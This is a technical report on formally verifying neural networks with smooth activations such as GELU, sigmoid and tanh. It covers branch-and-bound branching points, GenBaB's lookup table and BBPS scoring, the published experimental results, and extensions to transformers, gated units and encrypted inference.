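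Splitting can still take exponential time, because dividing the intervals of n neurons into k pieces each can produce kⁿ cases. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) point out that just halving every interval in a network of 400 neurons could create 2⁴⁰⁰ cases. A practical verifier can split only a few neurons, so each split has to remove as much error as possible.

### Midpoint, zero, minimum or inflection point

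The natural places to split a GELU neuron's interval are the interval's midpoint, zero, GELU's minimum, and GELU's inflection points. The midpoint can be computed without knowing the function, and zero is the right choice for ReLU.

One way to compare split points is to add the areas between the upper and lower lines in the two halves. The areas in the following table are original calculations, not published results. Each half uses the sound upper and lower lines with the least area between them.

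| Branching point | Total area on [−2, 1] | Total area on [−5, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 1.66 | 3.25 |
| Inflection point, −1.414 | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Minimum, −0.752 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Midpoint, −0.5 or −2 | 0.34 | 1.72 |
| Zero | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Best point, about −0.25 or −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

On [−2, 1], the midpoint and zero do about equally well, and the best point lies between them. On [−5, 1], the midpoint, −2, is the worst of the four. GELU is almost straight between −5 and −2, so splitting there cuts off a piece that contributed little of the error. The other half, [−2, 1], still has its full area of 1.66.

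The best split points lie fairly close to zero because GELU curves most strongly there. Splitting at the inflection point −√2 leaves one side of these intervals entirely concave and the other entirely convex, so the simplest line rules apply to both. But it doesn't divide the most strongly curved part.

GELU's minimum, at −0.752, has no special effect on the bounding lines. Adding a linear term such as 0.3x to the function moves or removes the minimum, but every sound line gains the same 0.3x, so the gap between the lines is unchanged at every point. Only curvature affects that gap, and GELU's curvature at −0.752 is not unusual. The minimum does affect output ranges, but the three-case rule already gives those exactly without a split.

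The choice of where to split also arises for sigmoid and tanh. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) justify zero as the split point for ReLU because it is the function's only corner and splitting there makes both halves exact. Neither reason applies to a smooth function, so for tanh and sigmoid they choose the point that minimises the area after the split.

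The idea is older than neural network verification. In global optimisation, Speakman and Lee (2017), in *On branching-point selection for trilinear monomials in spatial branch-and-bound*, use it for products of three variables, with volume in place of area. They also list what the solvers of the time did by default. Most of these solvers started from the variable's value x̂ in the solution of the current relaxation and moved it towards the midpoint m:

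p = αx̂ + (1 − α)m,

with α = 0.75 in ANTIGONE, 0.70 in BARON and 0.25 in COUENNE. SCIP mostly used x̂ itself, or the nearest point in the middle 60% of the interval. On [−2, 1] with x̂ = 0.5, the four solvers would split at 0.25, 0.2, −0.25 and 0.4. Developers had tuned these settings on large collections of test problems, and the spread shows how little they agreed.

### GenBaB's lookup table

GenBaB chooses its branching points by area. For an interval [l, u] and a candidate point p, let L₁ and U₁ be the lower and upper lines on [l, p], and L₂ and U₂ those on [p, u]. Shi and colleagues define the tightness loss as

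∫ₗᵖ (U₁(x) − L₁(x)) dx + ∫ₚᵘ (U₂(x) − L₂(x)) dx

and take the p between l and u that makes it smallest. Each integral is simply the width of its half times the gap at that half's midpoint.

Finding the best p is the slow part. The lines change with p and may need a binary search for their contact points, and a verifier that repeated all this for every neuron in every case would spend much of its time on it. GenBaB does the work in advance:

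1. It goes through the possible intervals with endpoints between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01.
2. For each interval it tries the candidate points p, also in steps of 0.01, and computes the tightness loss.
3. It stores the best p in a table.
4. During verification it looks up the stored interval closest to the neuron's actual one and splits at the stored point.
5. If the table gives no valid point, it splits at the midpoint.

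For example, a neuron with the interval [−2.004, 0.998] gets the entry for [−2, 1]. If an interval is so short that no grid point lies strictly between its endpoints, the verifier can use the midpoint rule instead.

There are 1,001 possible endpoints, which give 500,500 intervals and about 167 million choices of l, p and u. Shi and colleagues build the table once per model and reuse it for every image. Building it took 82 seconds for GELU, 49 for sigmoid, 55 for tanh and 112 for sine, and the experiments ran on a single NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti. A table for a function of one input takes about 4 MB, the size of 1,001 × 1,001 four-byte numbers. Operations with two inputs, such as multiplication, have four interval endpoints, and their table takes 800 MB even with a coarser step of 0.1.

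In principle, a single SiLU table works for Swish units with any positive β. Swish is SiLU with both axes scaled by 1/β, so all areas scale by the same factor, 1/β². The best split point for Swish on [l, u] is therefore SiLU's best split point on [βl, βu], divided by β.

The best split point can be far from the middle of the interval. For sine on [−2, 3], the midpoint is 0.5, but Shi and colleagues report an optimised point of 1.52, close to the curve's peak at π/2. As with GELU, this point is near a place where the function bends most.

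Sometimes several functions take the same value as input. In an LSTM, for example, one value can go to both a tanh and a multiplication. Splitting that value's interval changes the lines for all of these functions, so GenBaB picks the split point that minimises the sum of their losses. An earlier version, *CROWN BaB*, allowed any number of branches per split, but the published method always makes two.

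The table gives better results than always splitting at the midpoint, and its effect on GELU networks is one of the larger ones in the experiments.

### What area leaves out

Area describes one neuron in isolation, a point Kern and colleagues make about lines that also applies to branching points. In the earlier example of two neurons that share an input z, suppose z is in [−2, 1] and h is their difference plus 0.12. The lower bound then depends on the larger of the two halves' gaps, not on the total area. The split with the least area, at −0.25, leaves gaps of about 0.087 and 0.129, so the right half stays unproved because its gap exceeds 0.12. A split at −0.15 has a larger total area, but its gaps are 0.111 and 0.106, so both halves are proved.

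The stored points also depend on the lines the verifier draws. Tuning later moves those lines, so a table computed from one set can miss the best point for the final set. The solver rule has an advantage here because x̂ comes from the problem at hand, while a table returns the same p for a given interval in every network and for every image.

The table has no entries for intervals that extend beyond [−5, 5]. This does little harm if the whole interval lies outside that range, since GELU is almost straight there. It matters more for an interval such as [−12, 3], where the area without a split is about 24. Splitting at the midpoint, −4.5, reduces the area only to 12.5, while splitting at zero reduces it to 1.4. (These are again original calculations.) The closest entry is for [−5, 3], and its best point is near zero and would work well, so using a neighbouring entry is much safer here than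 splitting at the midpoint.

Minimising area also treats every value of z in the interval as equally important. Speakman and Lee justify the use of volume with a similar assumption, that the optimal solution is equally likely to lie anywhere in the relaxation. Pre-activations in a real network are not spread evenly over [l, u]. The interval is only a proven enclosure, and most inputs can produce values in a small part of it. Albool and Shoukry observed this in networks with polynomial activations, where the pre-activations clustered so tightly that halving an interval left almost all of the input region in one of the two cases.

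Their method therefore samples inputs, computes the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's pre-activation, and separates out a narrow central interval around the cluster. This splits each neuron's interval into three pieces, so splitting k neurons independently would create 3ᵏ cases. Instead, they split further only the case in which all earlier neurons stay in their central intervals, which gives at most 2k + 1 cases. The samples affect only where the cuts fall. The cases still cover the whole input region, so an unrepresentative sample can lead to unhelpful splits but can't make the result unsound.

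## Branch and bound: which neuron to split, and what it gains

GenBaB's lookup table gives the point at which to split a neuron's interval, but the verifier must also choose which neuron to split. Even a small image network has hundreds of candidates, each split turns one problem into two, and Shi and colleagues gave the verifier only five minutes per image in their experiments. GenBaB tracks the undecided cases in a loop and ranks the neurons with a scoring rule.

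### The loop

GenBaB first runs linear bound propagation without any splits. If that doesn't prove the property, it puts the problem into a pool of undecided cases, where each case is a list of pre-activation intervals. Shi and colleagues then repeat these steps:

1. Take a case out of the pool.
2. Choose a neuron and look up its branching point p.
3. Create two new cases, one with that neuron's interval cut to [l, p] and one with it cut to [p, u].
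4. Compute a lower bound on h for each new case.
5. Discard a case if its bound is above zero, and otherwise put it into the pool.

If the pool becomes empty, the property holds. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the initial bound is −0.20 and the first split gives bounds of −0.06 and 0.04. The verifier discards the case with 0.04 and splits the other at a different neuron, which gives 0.01 and 0.03. Both bounds are positive, so the verifier discards these cases too and the pool is empty. The three discarded cases cover every input in the box, so h is positive throughout. The verifier made only two splits because it did not split the case it had already proved.

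The order in which the verifier takes cases from the pool matters less than the choice of neuron, since a proof has to deal with every case. BaBSR, an influential method for ReLU networks, starts with the case that has the lowest bound, according to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021).

If branch and bound stops early, the lowest bound in the pool is still a sound lower bound on h over the whole box, and it is usually tighter than the initial one. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore stops the loop early when used as a fast incomplete verifier.

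### How a split becomes part of the bound

For each split, the verifier uses a Lagrange multiplier μ to account for the inputs that the case excludes. *Beta-CROWN* introduced this technique for ReLU networks, and GenBaB uses it for other activations.

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, and a neuron with z = x₁ + x₂ that the verifier has split at zero. Suppose that in the case z ≥ 0 the backward pass gives

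h ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.6.

The minimum over the box is −0.9, at x₁ = x₂ = −0.5. But z is −1 there, so this input belongs to the other case. Subtracting μz for some μ ≥ 0 leaves a sound lower bound, since z is never negative in this case:

h ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.6 − μ(x₁ + x₂) = (2 − μ)x₁ + (1 − μ)x₂ + 0.6.

With μ = 1, x₂ cancels and the minimum over the box rises to 0.1, which proves the case. With μ = 3, the minimum is −0.9 again, so a poor choice of μ gives a loose bound, though still a valid one.

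In a deep network, when the backward pass reaches the split neuron, the verifier adds −μz + μp in the case z ≥ p, or μz − μp in the case z ≤ p. It then continues towards the input as usual, so the extra work is small. Each split in a case has its own multiplier μ, which the verifier can tune together with the contact points of the tangents.

The multipliers also help the verifier detect empty cases, whose conditions no input meets. These can arise after several splits, particularly in deep networks, where the proven intervals are wider than the true ranges. In the example above, z can't exceed 1, so a case that requires z ≥ 1.2 is empty. Adding μ(1.2 − z) raises the lower bound by at least 0.2μ, so a large enough μ makes the bound positive and the verifier discards the case. Without multipliers, the verifier could keep splitting an empty case.

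### Why the other intervals stay the same

A split also narrows the true range of many other neurons. If a first-layer neuron is confined to [l, p], fewer values can reach the second layer. The verifier could recompute all later intervals and draw tighter lines there too.

GenBaB doesn't update the intervals of later neurons after a split, because each new interval needs its own lower and upper bound. In a network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, a split in the first layer affects up to 1,000 later neurons, so updating them would take up to 2,000 extra bounds for each new case, just to compute one bound on h. Keeping the old intervals is sound, because an interval that holds for all inputs also holds for the inputs in one case.

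The drawback is that later lines stay as loose as they were at the start, except where tuning improves them. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), which introduced BaBSR, measured this effect on ReLU networks by shrinking the input region step by step. Rebuilding all the intervals at each step gave much tighter bounds than keeping the old ones, and the difference was larger in a deeper network. GenBaB therefore makes less progress per split so that it can make many more splits.

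### Many cases at once

Cases don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many of them at once. GenBaB keeps the pool of cases in main memory, loads them onto the GPU in batches, and adjusts the batch size to the available GPU memory. Each case needs about as much memory as running the network once, since the verifier doesn't recompute the other intervals.

Wang and colleagues compared BaBSR with β-CROWN on ReLU networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the original BaBSR, which solves a linear program for every case with a general-purpose solver, handled an average of 1,021 branches per property in 2,368 seconds. With the same rule for choosing neurons, β-CROWN handled 509,609 in 226 seconds, and the share of properties that hit the one-hour limit fell from 36% to 6%.

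That is about 2,250 branches per second. At that speed, the verifier could process about 675,000 branches in the five minutes that Shi and colleagues allow. If every branch needs further splitting, the number of branches doubles with each level, so 675,000 are enough for only about 18 levels. The verifier can therefore split only a small fraction of the neurons on any path, and it has to choose them well.

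### Scoring the neurons

Trying every split and keeping the best would be the most reliable way to choose a neuron. But a 4×500 network (four layers of 500 neurons) has up to 2,000 candidates, so a single decision would need up to 4,000 bounds, two per split. Verifiers therefore estimate the result of each split with a score that is faster to compute.

BaBSR's score uses two constants in the bound, one from the neuron's bias and the other from the intercept of its upper line. For a ReLU neuron with the interval [−1, 1] and a coefficient of −1 in the bound on h, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5, so the intercept lowers the bound by 0.5. Splitting at zero removes the intercept from both halves, because ReLU is exactly 0 in one and z in the other.

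The split also changes the slope of the line, and with it every term that the bound collects from earlier layers. BaBSR ignores those terms so that a single backward pass gives the scores of all neurons. Including them could take two further backward passes per neuron. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* justifies this with the empirical observation that the two constants usually account for most of the improvement when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes. When all the scores are close to zero, they become unreliable, and the method switches to another rule, such as a random choice.

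Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses such scores only to shortlist neurons. It then computes a bound for each one and picks the one with the best bound. In the *Beta-CROWN* experiment above, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the average number of branches from 509,609 to 208,018 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. The bounding method was the same, so the gain came entirely from choosing better neurons.

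### The shortcut in GenBaB

GenBaB's rule, *bound propagation with shortcuts* or BBPS, keeps the terms that BaBSR drops. It can do so cheaply because the verifier has already done most of the work. To find each neuron's pre-activation interval at the start, the verifier derived two linear functions of the network's input that enclose z:

a·x + c ≤ z ≤ a′·x + c′, for every x in the box.

BBPS stores these functions and reuses them to score a candidate neuron:

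1. Look up the neuron's branching point and draw new lines for each half.
2. Use the new lines to write the bound on h as Az + C, where C collects the constants from all neurons.
3. Replace z by its stored lower function if A is positive, or by its stored upper function if A is negative.
4. Minimise the result over the input box.

The third step goes directly from the neuron to the input, regardless of how many layers lie between them. The result is an estimate of the bound in each half.

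The table compares two candidate neurons, P and Q, in an invented example with two inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and a current bound of −0.30. For each neuron, it shows the half of the split with the lower estimate, because the verifier has to prove both halves. Both neurons have zero bias, so the BaBSR-style estimate is the constant in the first row.

| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on h at the neuron | 0.6z + 0.10 | 0.1z + 0.02 |
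| Stored lower function for z | 0.8x₁ − 0.2x₂ − 0.05 | 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.10 |
| Bound on h at the input | 0.48x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 0.07 | 0.05x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01 |
| BBPS estimate | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| BaBSR-style estimate | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A rule that uses only the constants selects P. But P's bound still contains 0.6z, and some inputs make z strongly negative. BBPS includes this term and selects Q, whose split brings the bound much closer to zero.

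BBPS is only an estimate. The stored functions date from the initial verification, so they don't reflect later splits, and the shortcut is looser than a backward pass through every layer. A wrong score can waste a split but can't produce a false proof, because the verifier then computes a sound bound for each new case.

On ReLU networks, BBPS has little advantage over BaBSR. Shi and colleagues tested both on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a small convolutional ReLU network, and BaBSR verified 45.6% while BBPS verified 46.0%. Current verifiers give BaBSR a backup score, based on the intercept of the upper line, for neurons whose main score is tiny. With that addition, both rules verified 46.2%. No such backup score exists yet for general activations, where the intercept poorly predicts how much a split helps.

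The difference was larger on a benchmark from electricity supply. A network outputs how much each power plant should generate, and the verifier checks this output against physical constraints that contain sines, products and squares. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 instances. When the verifier split only ReLU neurons, it proved 18 of the other 22 with FSB and 21 with BBPS. GenBaB, which can split the inputs of any nonlinear operation, proved all 22.

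### Splitting before and after GenBaB

Some methods before GenBaB also split neurons with smooth activations, but the ones Shi and colleagues discuss do so only for S-shaped functions such as sigmoid and tanh. One is VeriNet, by Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes it as a complete verifier for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Its splitting rule accounts for how a split affects the lines in later layers, which GenBaB leaves unchanged. VeriNet also relies on linear programming and needs a commercial solver for large networks.

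*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses failed proofs to choose where to refine. The method first encloses each sigmoid between two lines and searches the relaxed network for a counterexample. If it finds one, it checks whether the values at each neuron match the real sigmoid. Suppose a neuron has input 1 and output 0.9 in the counterexample. The real sigmoid of 1 is 0.731, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then rules it out by adding an upper bound made of two segments that meet on the curve at input 1. It then searches again.

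The meeting point acts as a branching point chosen for the specific problem, whereas GenBaB's table depends only on the interval. To keep the problem small, Wu and colleagues add at most 30 such bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round.

The published recipe for the segments assumes an S-shaped function, but the same idea would work for GELU, whose slope always lies between −0.129 and 1.129. A lower bound that touches the graph at p is therefore always sound if its segments have slope 1.129 to the left of p and −0.129 to the right. Tighter segments usually exist, but these two already exclude any spurious point below the graph at p.

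Shi and colleagues compared these methods on four sigmoid networks trained on MNIST:

| Images verified, of 100 | 6×100 | 6×200 | 9×100 | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 65 | 81 | 56 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | 65 | 75 | 96 | 63 |
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 62 | 81 | 62 | 84 |
| GenBaB | 71 | 83 | 62 | 92 |
| Ceiling from attacks | 93 | 99 | 92 | 97 |

The result of 96 exceeds its ceiling and is probably unsound. On the 6×200 network, α,β-CROWN matches VeriNet without any splits, so good bounding lines and tuning can work as well as a complete search with weaker bounds.

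Later work on choosing splits has mostly returned to ReLU. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a splitting rule for ReLU neurons, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also deals with ReLU splits. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which is about control systems, defines a neuron split as fixing the sign of a ReLU's input. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes splitting as typical for piecewise linear activations but notes that it has also succeeded with general ones.

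Combining GenBaB with SLiR, the line-tuning method of Kern and colleagues, looks feasible because the envelope SLiR builds for a layer also covers every smaller interval splitting creates. The combination could help most with SiLU, since α-CROWN still decomposes it and GenBaB's published experiments don't include it.

### Results on GELU networks

Shi and colleagues trained three fully connected GELU networks on CIFAR-10, of sizes 4×100, 4×200 and 4×500. They used adversarial training, which searches for harmful perturbations of each training image and trains the network on the results. Pixels could change by up to 1/255 in both training and verification. They write that without this training, networks are so easy to fool that verification would work only for much smaller perturbations.

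They then removed every image that plain CROWN, with fixed lines and no splitting, could verify, and every image for which an attack found a counterexample. They kept the first 100 of the rest. The time limit was 300 seconds per instance.

| Instances verified, of 100 | 4×100 | 4×200 | 4×500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, tuned lines without splitting | 44 | 33 | 27 |
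| Splitting with BaBSR, at midpoints | 64 | 54 | 39 |
| Splitting with BBPS, at midpoints | 74 | 59 | 36 |
| GenBaB: BBPS and the lookup table | 82 | 65 | 39 |

Splitting nearly doubled the count on the two smaller networks and raised it by almost half on the largest. The verifier can use the full five minutes when it splits neurons, whereas without splitting it soon runs out of steps to perform and the count stops rising.

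The method also works on convolutional networks. Shi and colleagues trained a small GELU network with two residual blocks, where shortcut connections add a layer's input back to its output. They used adversarial training with perturbations of up to 2/255. The number of verified instances rose from 24 to 74, the largest gain on any of their GELU networks.

### Which part of the method helps

The middle rows of the table separate three changes: splitting at all, choosing neurons with BBPS, and choosing branching points from the lookup table. For each activation, the next table adds up the extra instances each change brought across all the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. These sums are calculated from the published counts.

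| Extra instances verified | GELU, 3 networks | Sigmoid, 4 networks | Tanh, 2 networks | Sine, 3 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting with BaBSR, at midpoints | 53 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| BBPS instead of BaBSR | 12 | 55 | 16 | 87 |
| Lookup table instead of midpoints | 17 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

For sigmoid, tanh and sine, the simplest form of splitting helps little, and BBPS matters most. For GELU, simple splitting already provides about two thirds of the gain, and the lookup table contributes more than BBPS. A likely reason is that GELU resembles ReLU. A score designed for ReLU may still rank GELU neurons fairly well, while the midpoint of an interval can be far from the bend near zero, where a split helps most.

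On the 4×500 network, the largest, the full method verifies 39 instances, the same number as BaBSR with midpoints, so the two refinements together gain nothing over simple splitting there. BBPS with midpoints verifies only 36. The difference of three could come from a few proofs that finish just before or after the time limit. It could also arise because BBPS scores neurons only by the gain from the next split, and the neuron with the best immediate gain doesn't necessarily lead to the shortest proof.

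### What the filtering does to the counts

Plain CROWN verifies zero instances in the table only because Shi and colleagues removed all those it could verify. The comparison therefore includes only instances where a better method could make a difference, which also makes the gains look larger than they would on a full test set.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that plain CROWN verifies 500 of 1,000 images and an attack breaks another 300. Filtering out both groups leaves 200 hard images. If tuned lines verify 44% of these and GenBaB verifies 82%, the number of hard images verified nearly doubles, from 88 to 164. Counting the 500 that plain CROWN verifies, the share of all images verified rises from 59% to 66%.

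For the same reason, the counts are not comparable with those for SLiR, which come from different networks and an unfiltered set of images. They also don't isolate the effect of network size. Each network has its own hard instances, so the 100 images for the 4×500 network are not the same as those for the 4×100 network. The 18 instances that GenBaB does not verify on the smallest network may include some that aren't robust, because an attack can miss a counterexample.

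### Loose starting bounds

Shi and colleagues also tried larger perturbations on 4×100 networks. Splitting raised the number of GELU instances verified from 39 to 65 at 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255.

This is partly because bounds loosen quickly. An input box that is eight times as wide makes every pre-activation interval in the first layer eight times as wide. On short intervals, the gap between GELU's two bounding lines grows with the square of the width, so it can be up to 64 times as large. The looser lines then widen the intervals in the next layer, and so on.

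Splitting works best when a few neurons cause most of the error. If a hundred neurons each lower the bound by 0.05, they lower it by 5 in total. Splitting 18 of them recovers at most 0.9, and even this takes hundreds of thousands of cases if no case can be discarded early. GenBaB also keeps the original intervals of all unsplit neurons, so loose intervals in later layers stay loose until the verifier splits those neurons too.

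Splitting also added nothing on two MNIST networks. The count stayed at 62 on the 9×100 sigmoid network and at 65 on a 6×100 tanh network. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose, possibly because these networks had no robust training.

The size of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation, though. At 8/255, splitting still raised the count from 16 to 37 for sigmoid, from 11 to 19 for tanh and from 2 to 22 for sine. Those functions have bounded outputs, which limits how much width one layer can pass to the next. A sigmoid's output never spans more than 1, while GELU's output range on the interval [0, 10] is as wide as the input. This may be why large perturbations affect GELU more. It is also possible that few provable instances were left, since the published results for 8/255 don't include the number remaining after filtering.

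## Transformers: GELU layers, gated units and replaced activations

In a transformer layer, attention mixes information between positions (words in a text or patches of an image). A small feed-forward network containing the activation function then processes each position separately. Verifiers bound GELU and SiLU there with the same lines as in any other network, but attention tends to widen the activations' input intervals.

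### Vision Transformers with ReLU

Shi and colleagues trained four small Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, with one or two layers and three or six attention heads (parallel attention computations). They used the same perturbation size and image filtering as in their main GELU experiments. DeepT, in the first row, is an earlier verifier built for transformers.

| Instances verified | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads |
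|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Splitting ReLU neurons only | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| GenBaB | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 |
| Instances left after filtering | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 |

All four models use ReLU, so these gains, though among GenBaB's largest, are not evidence about GELU transformers. Splitting ReLU neurons alone provides 213 of the 220 extra instances. Splitting the inputs of the models' products, divisions, squares, roots and exponentials as well adds only seven. A GELU version of these models would probably gain less from each split, because GELU is still curved on both sides of it.

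The same verifier, GenBaB, does much worse on larger attention networks. Shi and colleagues also tested three single-layer attention networks on 500 MNIST images each. GenBaB verified 450 of the at most 463 images that could be verified on the smallest network, and 232 of at most 482 on the largest.

### How attention widens the intervals

For each pair of positions, attention computes a score by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the "value" vectors, multiplied by these weights. The verifier therefore has to bound products of two uncertain numbers both before and after the softmax.

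If q₀ and k₀ are the lower ends of the intervals for q and k, the step that bounded Swish as a product of x and its gate gives a plane below qk:

qk ≥ k₀q + q₀k − q₀k₀.

The error of this plane is exactly (q − q₀)(k − k₀), so it can be as large as the product of the two interval widths. If both intervals are 0.1 wide, the error is at most 0.01. But a score adds up many products, for example 64 in a model of width 512 with eight equal heads, so the errors can add up to 0.64. Before the softmax, attention divides each score by the square root of the number of products, here 8, which reduces the error to 0.08. Exponentiating turns that into a factor of about 1.08. If the intervals are 0.5 wide, the error is 25 times as large, and the factor is about 7.4.

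Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. If the proven lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the bound on the quotient becomes very large, and so do the intervals in later layers.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds on products. A second plane follows in the same way from the upper ends of the two intervals. Taking whichever plane is higher at each point cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. The result is no longer a single plane, though, and linear bound propagation needs one. Liu and colleagues therefore write the higher of two planes L₁ and L₂ as

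L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

and replace ReLU(x) by a line αx below it, with α between 0 and 1. This gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, a weighted average of the two planes, and the verifier can tune α to tighten the final bound. Shi and colleagues had already added the same family of planes to α,β-CROWN, without using ReLU to derive it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten text classifiers that judge whether a review is positive. Eight are standard transformers with one to six layers, and two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. Each test perturbs the vector that represents one word and searches for the largest perturbation the verifier can certify. With one layer, tuning α made little difference compared with an earlier verifier that always uses the same plane. With six layers, the certified perturbation was up to 3.6 times as large, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times.

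All ten models use ReLU, including TinyBERT, although BERT itself uses GELU. The standard models also use a simplified layer normalisation that leaves out division by the standard deviation, so the verifier doesn't have to handle it. The new method itself uses ReLU only to combine planes, so it should work equally well with GELU's tangents and chords.

### SwiGLU and GEGLU

Gated units add another product inside the feed-forward network. Let u and v be two different weighted sums of the same input. The two common gated units compute

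SwiGLU: Swish(u)·v, usually with β = 1, so SiLU(u)·v

GEGLU: GELU(u)·v

and a further layer of weights then mixes the results. Fitting lines to the whole function, which avoids the loss from decomposing GELU into x and Φ(x), doesn't work directly here because the output depends on two numbers.

The example network from the start of the report shows how much precision is at stake. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Take

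u = x₁ + x₂, v = x₁ − x₂ and y = GELU(u)·v.

Both u and v lie in [−1, 1], and GELU(u) lies in [−0.170, 0.841]. Multiplying the intervals gives [−0.841, 0.841] for y. The lower end would require u = 1 and v = −1, but u is 1 only when both inputs are 0.5, and then v is 0. The true range of y is about [−0.176, 0.176], so the interval is nearly five times too wide.

Linear bounds recover a little of this. Write g for GELU(u). The two planes below the product are

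y ≥ −g − 0.170v − 0.170

y ≥ g + 0.841v − 0.841.

To get a bound in terms of the inputs, the verifier replaces g in the upper formula by its chord, 0.5u + 0.341, and in the lower formula by its tangent at zero, 0.5u. The resulting lower bounds on y are −1.011 and −1.683, both worse than interval arithmetic. A weighted average does better. With weights of two thirds and one third, the planes give

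y ≥ −0.333g + 0.167v − 0.394

and, with the chord in place of g,

y ≥ −0.167u + 0.167v − 0.508 = −0.334x₂ − 0.508.

The true minimum is −0.675, and the bound is nearly four times as far from zero, even though these weights are almost optimal. Most of the gap comes from the planes, which have to hold for every combination of g and v in their intervals, including g = 0.841 with v = −1, which no input produces.

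Gated units also amplify wide intervals. If u lies in [−10, 10], a plain GELU neuron outputs values in [−0.17, 10]. If v lies in the same interval and the verifier ignores that u and v depend on the same input, the output range of a GEGLU unit is [−100, 100]. Doubling the input intervals roughly doubles the range of the plain neuron but quadruples that of the gated unit.

The closest match to SwiGLU in Shi and colleagues' experiments is the LSTM, which multiplies sigmoid outputs by other values. On LSTMs trained on CIFAR-10, splitting raised the number of verified instances out of 100 only from 16 to 20 with 32 hidden units, and from 9 to 14 with 64. The comparison is loose because an LSTM repeats its multiplications at each time step.

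### LeakyReLU in place of GELU

Another option is to change the network to make it easier to verify. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, using LeakyReLU instead of GELU. LeakyReLU returns x for positive inputs and a fixed small multiple of x for negative ones, so its graph is two straight pieces. Somani also replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear in the scores, and later removed layer normalisation.

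| Model | Loss on OpenWebText | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with GELU and softmax | 3.134 | 52.98 |
| With sparsemax | 3.197 | 55.72 |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | 57.19 |
| The same, without layer normalisation | 3.206 | 52.51 |

Lower is better in both columns. LeakyReLU did not measurably worsen results on OpenWebText, which the models were trained on, but it raised perplexity on WikiText-103 by about 2.6%. Both comparisons are between models that already used sparsemax, so they don't measure LeakyReLU's effect on an otherwise standard GPT-2. The last model had 5,000 extra training steps, which may explain its better WikiText score.

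The proof concerns a small circuit, inside a further modified model, that selects a single or a double quotation mark to end a quotation. The circuit consists of the word embeddings, the feed-forward network of the first layer and one attention head. Somani replaced the head's learned attention pattern with a short symbolic program, then proved that, on 1,280 fixed prompts, the circuit always selects the correct mark, is unaffected by irrelevant content and needs each of its three connections. The selection also stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the circuit's final internal vector.

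LeakyReLU makes this proof simple. For a fixed prompt, the sign of every activation input is known, so each neuron multiplies its input by a constant. The circuit can then be computed exactly with fractions, and checking all four properties took 67 seconds. With GELU, the verifier would have to enclose each activation value between two fractions. Because the prompts are fixed and the perturbation comes after the activation, the proof never bounds an activation over an interval. It gives little indication of how hard it would be to verify the model for a whole region of inputs.

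It also proves nothing about the original GPT-2, which has different weights, activation and attention. Somani makes no claim beyond the 1,280 prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside them. Even the modified model doesn't depend entirely on the symbolic program. When Somani disabled the two heads that had such programs, one of which is in the final circuit, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

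### Polynomials in place of GELU

Encrypted computation, which lets a server run a network on data without seeing it, requires a different replacement. The usual encryption scheme supports little beyond addition and multiplication, so engineers replace each activation with a polynomial that is accurate on a chosen interval. Outside that interval, the polynomial quickly grows in magnitude without bound and ruins the output.

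*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* describes an attack that used small rotations and pixel changes to cause such failures on 46.7% of test images for one CIFAR-10 network with GELU, whose designers had estimated its intervals from sample images. Pre-activation intervals proven with α-CROWN rule these failures out.

The next step is to bound the difference between GELU and its polynomial p. GELU itself is awkward to compare with p, so the method first builds a stand-in q that stays within 10⁻¹⁰ of GELU everywhere. Then

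|p(x) − GELU(x)| ≤ |p(x) − q(x)| + 10⁻¹⁰.

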